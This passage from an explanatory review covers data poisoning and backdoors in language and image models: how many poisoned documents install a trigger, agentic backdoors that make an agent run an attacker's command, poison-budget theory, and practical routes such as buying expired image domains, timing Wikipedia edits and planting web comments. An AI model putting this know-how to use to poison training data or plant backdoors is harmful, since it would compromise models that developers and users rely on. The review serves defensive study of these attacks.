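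The proportion of clean data can still affect how selectively a backdoor fires. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when there were at least as many clean samples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned samples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 were that selective. Both groups qualify if the bad event is "the model misbehaves on triggered requests". If the bad event also requires normal behaviour on all other requests, the adversary needs enough clean data as well as enough poison.

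### Backdoors that have to survive later training

Companies train a language model further after pretraining, usually on data they select themselves, and this can remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on clean examples of the correct behaviour, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero for a partly retrained open model.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then put each model through three further stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that operates a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

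Their main measure is best-of-32. They gave each model about 1,000 test requests containing the trigger, let it answer each one 32 times, and counted a request as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the command. They argue that an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try rate is the share of all answers that contained the command. With the more effective of two triggers, the results after all later training were:

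| Parameters | Best of 32: mean (range over three runs) | Single try: mean (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

Best-of-32 makes a weak backdoor look much stronger. For the middle size, an average of 51.9% of requests succeeded at least once in 32 answers. That figure would have been 97.5% if every answer had an independent 10.9% chance of containing the command. The actual rate was lower because the successes cluster in some runs and on some requests, while other requests hardly ever set off the backdoor.

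On average, success rose with size for both triggers. With the less effective trigger, best-of-32 success was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Poisoned models almost never produced the command without a trigger, and unpoisoned models never produced it at all.

The wording of the poisoned samples mattered at least as much as model size. Writing them differently, with the same poison rate and trigger, lowered the largest model's best-of-32 rate from 92.7% to 3.2%.

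A poison rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 short documents here. Hu and colleagues also tested far fewer documents, with one run per setting. The table shows best-of-32 results after all later training, and a dash marks a combination they did not run.

| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
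|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | more effective | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | less effective | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | more effective | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | less effective | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | less effective | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

In all five runs, 250 documents had no effect, so that number isn't enough in every setting. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the behaviour here was more complicated and had to survive later training. The documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens instead of 1,680, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much poisoned text.

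The last row also goes against the trend with model size, since the middle model did far better than the largest. The middle model's 20.8% is five times the average for models of that size trained on ten times as many poisoned documents. The corpora differed in size, and single runs vary so much that chance could explain either result.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the experiments so far, extra clean data made little difference to whether the trigger worked. However, in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the poison barely works without the extra clean data.

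In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned samples. The samples came from a model that habitually answered in German, but none of them contained any German. Every poisoned sample carried a cue that was missing from the clean ones. When trained on the poisoned samples alone, the model never answered in German. As the researchers added clean samples of the same kind, the share of German answers to questions with the cue rose, reaching 72.0% at 100,000 clean samples. For questions without the cue, the share stayed at 0%. These percentages are averages over three runs.

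More clean data also means more training steps, so they trained a model on the poisoned samples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. It still never answered in German. With 20 times as many poisoned samples and no clean data, the rate of German answers was at most 4.0%.

They then fixed the total at 30,000 samples and varied the poison rate. The effect was zero when all the data was clean, peaked at 58.7% when 30% was poisoned, and returned to zero when all of it was poisoned.

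Their explanation is that the poisoned samples leave the cause of the habit ambiguous. The cue and the task always occur together, so the model can attribute the habit to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean samples show the same task without the habit, which leaves the cue as the explanation. In a simple regression model with P poisoned and N clean samples, the share of the habit that the cue brings out is

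L = 1 / (1 + C/P + C/(A + sN)).

The variable s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. A and C describe how strongly training resists attributing the habit to the task and to the cue, respectively. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, A = 50 and C = 1,500, and with s = 1, 5,000 poisoned samples give L ≈ 3% on their own and 76% when combined with 100,000 clean samples. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + C/P) however much clean data is added, so a minimum number of poisoned samples is still needed. In the experiment, that minimum was about 500 with 100,000 clean samples.

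For a fixed total, L is largest at a poison rate of about √s/(1 + √s), which is 50% if the tasks are identical and 30% if s is about 0.18. The formula reproduces the rise and fall, but the constants were not measured independently, so the match is weak evidence for the mechanism.

The effect appears in more than one model and task. In a small image classifier, clean data raised the success rate of 500 poisoned images from 9.8% to 60.5% on kinds of image that were never poisoned, averaged over 20 runs. Unrelated clean data usually had little or no effect, and some poisons worked without any clean data. The language-model experiments only fine-tuned two fairly small models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

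The fall at high poison rates is consistent with the theory, in which a larger budget never hurts the adversary, because the budget is only the maximum number of samples the adversary may replace. An adversary allowed to replace all 30,000 samples can stop at 9,000, whereas an experiment with a 100% poison rate replaces all of them.

### Damage to general quality

The poison rate is the natural measure for damage to the model as a whole. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained poisoned and clean language models with the same architecture, amount of data and training schedule, without planting a backdoor. The poison raised perplexity on clean text, and the relative increase roughly followed a power law, proportional to rᵃ, where r is the poison rate and the exponent a was generally not a whole number.

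This is surprising because a smooth learner should give a = 2. Training on clean data brings the model to a minimum of the loss. A small poison rate r shifts the model by a distance proportional to r, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance.

Halder and colleagues propose that rare but informative examples cause the difference. In a simplified model that they solve exactly, the chance that an example's size exceeds u falls like u^(−t). The damage grows with the poison rate r like r^(t/(t+2)) if each feature of the data has only a few samples, and like r^(2−2/t) if each has very many. For t = 2, cutting the poison rate to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. A single poisoned sample can ruin what the learner has learned about a feature if clean samples are too scarce to dilute it.

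In the language models, the exponent changed during training and with model size, so there is no single law to extrapolate. The experiments also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and Halder and colleagues call for more work at low rates. They link the simplified model to real pretraining using assumptions they have not proved.

Still, the results are consistent with the backdoor experiments. At a poison rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues measured benchmark scores after pretraining that were within one percentage point of unpoisoned models' scores. A poison rate far too low to harm average quality can still include enough poisoned samples to create a backdoor.

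### Why 250 can be far below √n

The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones did too, the 13-billion-parameter model's 260-billion-token corpus held about 155 million documents. The square root of that is about 12,400, and with μ = δ = 1% the budget formula gives about 37,800 replacements, but 250 poisoned documents were enough in the experiment.

Other experiments fall on both sides of √n:

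| Experiment | Samples n | √n | Poisoned samples at success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 13 billion parameters, gibberish | 155 million | 12,400 | 250 |
| Pretraining, 600 million parameters, gibberish | 7.1 million | 2,700 | 250 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, language switch | 100,000 | 316 | 50–90 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, language switch | 1,000 | 32 | 50–90 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | about 550 | 23 | 23 |
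| Fine-tuning, hidden tool use | about 1,800–4,200 | 42–65 | about 1,000 |

These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a number of replacements that is enough for *every* deterministic learner and *every* event with starting probability μ. That number has to be enough even for a learner that counts votes, so far fewer replacements may be enough for a particular learner and event. Only a proof that fewer replacements can't force the event, such as a certificate, could rule this out, and ordinary pretraining comes with no such proof.

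Documents without the trigger contain no direct evidence about what should follow it, so they barely counteract the poisoned samples. A backdoor is therefore more like the earlier scam filter than a vote among all the samples, because the number of messages an adversary has to replace in the scam filter example doesn't depend on how much other mail there is.

The theorem also limits replacements to samples that honest collection could have produced, whereas experimenters write poisons to cause a specific behaviour. Clean training almost never produces that behaviour, so μ is practically zero and the formula gives a very large budget. Suppose that one clean document in a trillion matched the poison, and that the backdoor appeared exactly when a corpus contained 250 such documents. For 155 million documents, μ would be about 10^(−1445), and the formula's average budget would be about 507,000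 replacements, although the adversary would need at most 250. If honest collection could never produce such a document, μ would be zero and the theorem would not apply.

The low starting probability also explains why the count is above √n in some rows. The budget is close to √n only for events that are not too rare, and √n is neither a minimum nor a maximum for rarer events.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation of why purpose-built poisons are so efficient. They solve a simple mathematical model in which the adversary can lower the poison rate by using a stronger trigger, one that moves inputs further from ordinary ones. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong if the learner's features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the learner can adapt its features to the trigger.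 In experiments with small image data sets, they also found that a weaker trigger was enough when the learner could adapt its features.

This calculation explains why a few poisoned samples can be enough, but not why the number needed stays constant as the corpus grows. It assumes unlimited data, so its result depends only on the fraction of samples that are poisoned. With a fixed number of poisoned samples, a corpus 20 times as large would still need a trigger about twice as strong.

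### What three training runs can show

A theorem with δ = 1% guarantees success in 99% of training runs. Experiments with large models rarely measure success rates that precisely, because every run is expensive.

If an attack succeeds in all three runs, its true success probability could still be as low as 37%, since an attack with that probability succeeds three times in a row about 5% of the time. Three failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 63%. Showing with the same statistical confidence that an attack succeeds at least 99% of the time would take 299 successes in a row.

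Poisoning with 250 documents succeeded in all three runs of each of the eight set-ups, which is stronger evidence than three runs alone. If the success probability was the same in every set-up, 24 successes in 24 runs put it above 88%. By the same calculation, the success probability with 100 documents is below 12%. But pooling the runs assumes that model size and data size make no difference, which the experiment was meant to test.

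Testing one model on more prompts does not replace more training runs. Hu and colleagues collected about 32,000 answers per model, which measures each model accurately but does not show how much models vary between training runs. Suppose the bad event is a best-of-32 rate above 50% with the more effective trigger. It happened in none of the three runs at 0.6 billion parameters, one of three at 1.7 billion and all three at 4 billion. One occurrence in three runs is compatible with a probability from about 1% to 91%.

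The trend with size has somewhat better support. All three of the largest models did better than all three middle-sized ones, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if size made no difference. The ranges for the two smaller sizes overlap, and with the less effective trigger, the ranges overlap for every pair of neighbouring sizes.

Results vary most between runs when the number of poisoned samples is near the point where an attack begins to work. In one setting close to that point, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their random seed, and the backdoor worked on 23% to 99.7% of triggered requests, depending on the model. The final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so the developer would have had no warning from them.

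Repeating training with new seeds also estimates a slightly different probability from the one in the theorem. For a deterministic learner, μ and δ describe the randomness in drawing the training set, while a new seed changes the training program's own random numbers. If the clean documents stay the same, repeated runs estimate the probability of the bad event for that one training set, which could differ for another set of clean documents.

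## What outsiders can alter in real training data

In these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned samples into the training data themselves. An outsider first has to get them there, usually by changing something on the public web before anyone collects it. Anthropic acknowledges that whatever people post online might end up in a model's training data. The way a data set is collected determines how many samples an outsider can alter and how freely they can choose which ones.

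### Images on expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured what outsiders can alter in ten well-known image collections. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, the publishers of such collections distribute only a list of web addresses, with a caption or name for each image. Each user then downloads the images from those addresses. By that time some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can choose what image the next download returns, while the caption or name on the list stays the same.

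At 2022–2023 prices, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.01% and 0.61% of the images, depending on the collection. For $60 a year, an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of any collection. Older collections were generally more exposed, but even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

The table compares the square-root budget for μ = δ = 1% with the number of images that outsiders can alter, which is a lower bound in each case.

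| Collection | Images | Within reach for $1,000 | Square-root budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 60,000 | 190 | 740 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 2,600 | 5,500 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 14,400 | 10,500 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 204,000 | 61,300 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 747,000 | 82,900 |

For the three larger collections, an attacker could have spent $1,000 on domains and replaced more samples than the formula requires. But the formula assumes the attacker can replace any sample, including its caption, while someone who buys a domain can replace only the images hosted on it.

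To test whether such limited control is enough, Carlini and colleagues altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. For each of 20 targets, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection. The model assigned six of ten target images to the wrong class the researchers had chosen, and a filter for explicit content flagged nine of the ten harmless images they targeted. All 20 attacks shared one training run, so the rates do not measure how much results vary between runs.

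The researchers also bought a few of the expired domains and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned.

### How data-set owners responded

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the owners of six collections began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an optional check that rejects swapped images.

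The check also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file exactly. Most of the other online images had probably only been resized or recompressed. A user who insists on exact matches loses two thirds of the collection, which helps explain why the check is optional. Three large collections released after the paper's first version had no image hashes.

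Another solution is to distribute stored copies of the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, which is easier because its images are out of copyright.

### Encyclopedia edits and web comments

Developers who train on Wikipedia use periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an outsider could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way, with estimates for other languages ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

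The 2023 study suggested that Wikipedia save articles in random order, or wait a day for corrections before releasing a snapshot. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), joint guidance with agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, still described the snapshots as happening at known times. The agencies call both weaknesses viable threats, but their cost figures and percentages come from the 2023 study, so the guidance is not new evidence of how exposed current data sets are.

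Most training text now comes from general web crawls. In Dolma 3, a recent open collection, 97% of the documents come from the public archive Common Crawl and 0.067% from Wikipedia. Common Crawl stores the text of each page, so buying a domain after the crawl does not change the saved copy. An outsider has to put text on a page before the crawler visits it, and that text must then pass the developer's filters.

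In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment planted on someone else's website would reach training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed Dolma 3's filters. Multiplying these three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters mostly rejected pages for reasons other than the planted text.

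At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get text into 250 documents. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because it was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison favors the attacker, because the poisoned documents in those experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments average 37.5 words on a page of somebody else's text. The 3.4% may also be too high, because some sites would block automated comments.

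Graf and colleagues tested separately whether such comments affect a model. They pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short endorsements of one company or product over a rival. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the endorsed name in 63.7% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without poison. Further training on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour reduced the gap between the two from 11.2 points to 2.3. Poisoning 0.001% of that model's training tokens would take roughly 10,000 comments. At a 0.13% success rate, an attacker would have to make attempts on nearly eight million pages.

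### Attempts to seed public text

Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a planted page can change an answer without being in the training data. The effect ends once the operator blocks the page. Reports of "poisoned" chatbots often do not distinguish this from tampering with training data.

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, which says the articles entered the training data of major chatbots. The training-data claim rests on a report by the company NewsGuard, which found that chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of answers. But Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as referring to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests live search rather than training.

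A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), found a much smaller effect. Researchers repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. According to the paper, the chatbots' searches found little else. This explains the citations, but the audit could not rule out that training also had some influence.

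Researchers who want evidence about training have to test a model without search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) did this with the version of Llama 3.1 405B that had no chat training. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American biolabs in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The article, or copies of it, must therefore have been in the training data. This does not show that RT published it to influence models, or that the model would repeat the claim when asked about the subject.

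DFRLab also found that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Most were too recent to have been in that model's training data. DFRLab found no trace in the model of nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

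In early 2024, researchers in Sweden invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and described it in two blog posts and two deliberately absurd preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) records that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot later presented it as real. Chatbots could conceivably learn such a claim from only four documents in their training data, because no other text about an invented word contradicts them. But a search for the word would find the same documents, and the reports do not establish whether the false information came from training or from search.

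Some campaigns aim to damage models in general. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to feed crawlers faulty computer code. The campaign targets training, but its effect is unknown. A Reddit group with 46,000 followers got DuckDuckGo's search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) presents this as poisoning, but search summaries draw on live pages, so the report need not have come from altered training data.

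The closest thing to a claim of control through training comes from the security group 0DIN. It reports that a DeepSeek model ignored its safety rules while working without an internet connection, and attributes this to text that somebody had publicly posted months earlier to make models do so. Proving this would require a comparison with the same model trained without that text, because models sometimes break their rules anyway. According to The Stack, some observers spoke of poisoned training data in a similar case with an Alibaba model, but the person responsible said the method worked through the model's search tool.

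### Why the absence of a proven case is weak evidence

There appears to be no documented case in which an outsider forced a chosen outcome in a production model by altering its training data. This is stronger evidence against some outcomes than others. Audits would probably have noticed if propaganda had made popular chatbots repeat a false claim in most of their answers. But a backdoor could easily go unnoticed, and an attacker who had one would have good reason not to reveal it.

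Outsiders would find it hard to trace a model's suspicious answer to its cause, because most leading developers do not publish their training data and nobody outside can retrain the model without the suspect documents. Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in CC-3M, which showed advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. The search covered only those two datasets and one weakness, and in LAION-400M they could inspect only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed images.

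Claims of success are not much more reliable. According to the chatbot audit, Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Which budgets apply to an outsider

The square-root theorem does not guarantee that someone who posts text on the web can force a chosen training outcome. Unlike the theorem's adversary, this person mostly adds samples rather than replacing them, rarely knows which ones the developer will keep, and cannot retrain the developer's model to see what works.

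An outsider cannot make the scam filter fail by adding messages, however many, because it fails only if its training data contains no examples of the scam. The outsider would have to remove those examples.

Not seeing the training data can limit an outsider just as much. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a filter labels everything spam whenever its training set contains an even number of spam messages. An adversary who sees the whole set can force either outcome by replacing at most one message. But if the set contains even one honest message that an outsider has not seen, the probability that the filter labels everything spam stays at exactly 50%, however many messages the outsider writes. This filter is unrealistic, but a theorem about every deterministic learner has to cover it.

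The buyer of expired domains is closer to the theoretical adversary, replacing samples and able to download most of the others, but cannot choose which domains expire. If the samples on those domains are effectively a random selection, the bound for adversaries with fixed positions applies. Controlling 0.05% of the samples then guarantees only that an outcome's probability can be raised from 1% to at least 1.0023%. Controlling even a random 6.5%, the share estimated for English Wikipedia, guarantees only 1.35%. Both figures assume that the adversary controls whole samples, including captions, and can retrain the model many times to choose the replacements.

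The guarantees for defenders still hold against outsiders, who can do nothing that the stronger adversary could not, as long as the guarantees cover the kind of change an outsider can make. For example, a vote among separately trained models that withstands 50 insertions or deletions also withstands 50 added documents. A privacy guarantee has to cover added samples as well as replaced ones. Since one operator can publish thousands of pages, a developer might divide the training data among the models by website instead of by page. The 150 sites of the Pravda network could then change at most 150 votes, however many articles they published.

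For ordinary pretraining, which has no such guarantee, the backdoor experiments are the best guide to how many samples an outsider needs, because the researchers in the 250-document experiment, like an outsider, did not choose their documents to suit the clean data. The 250 includes only documents that get past collection and filtering.
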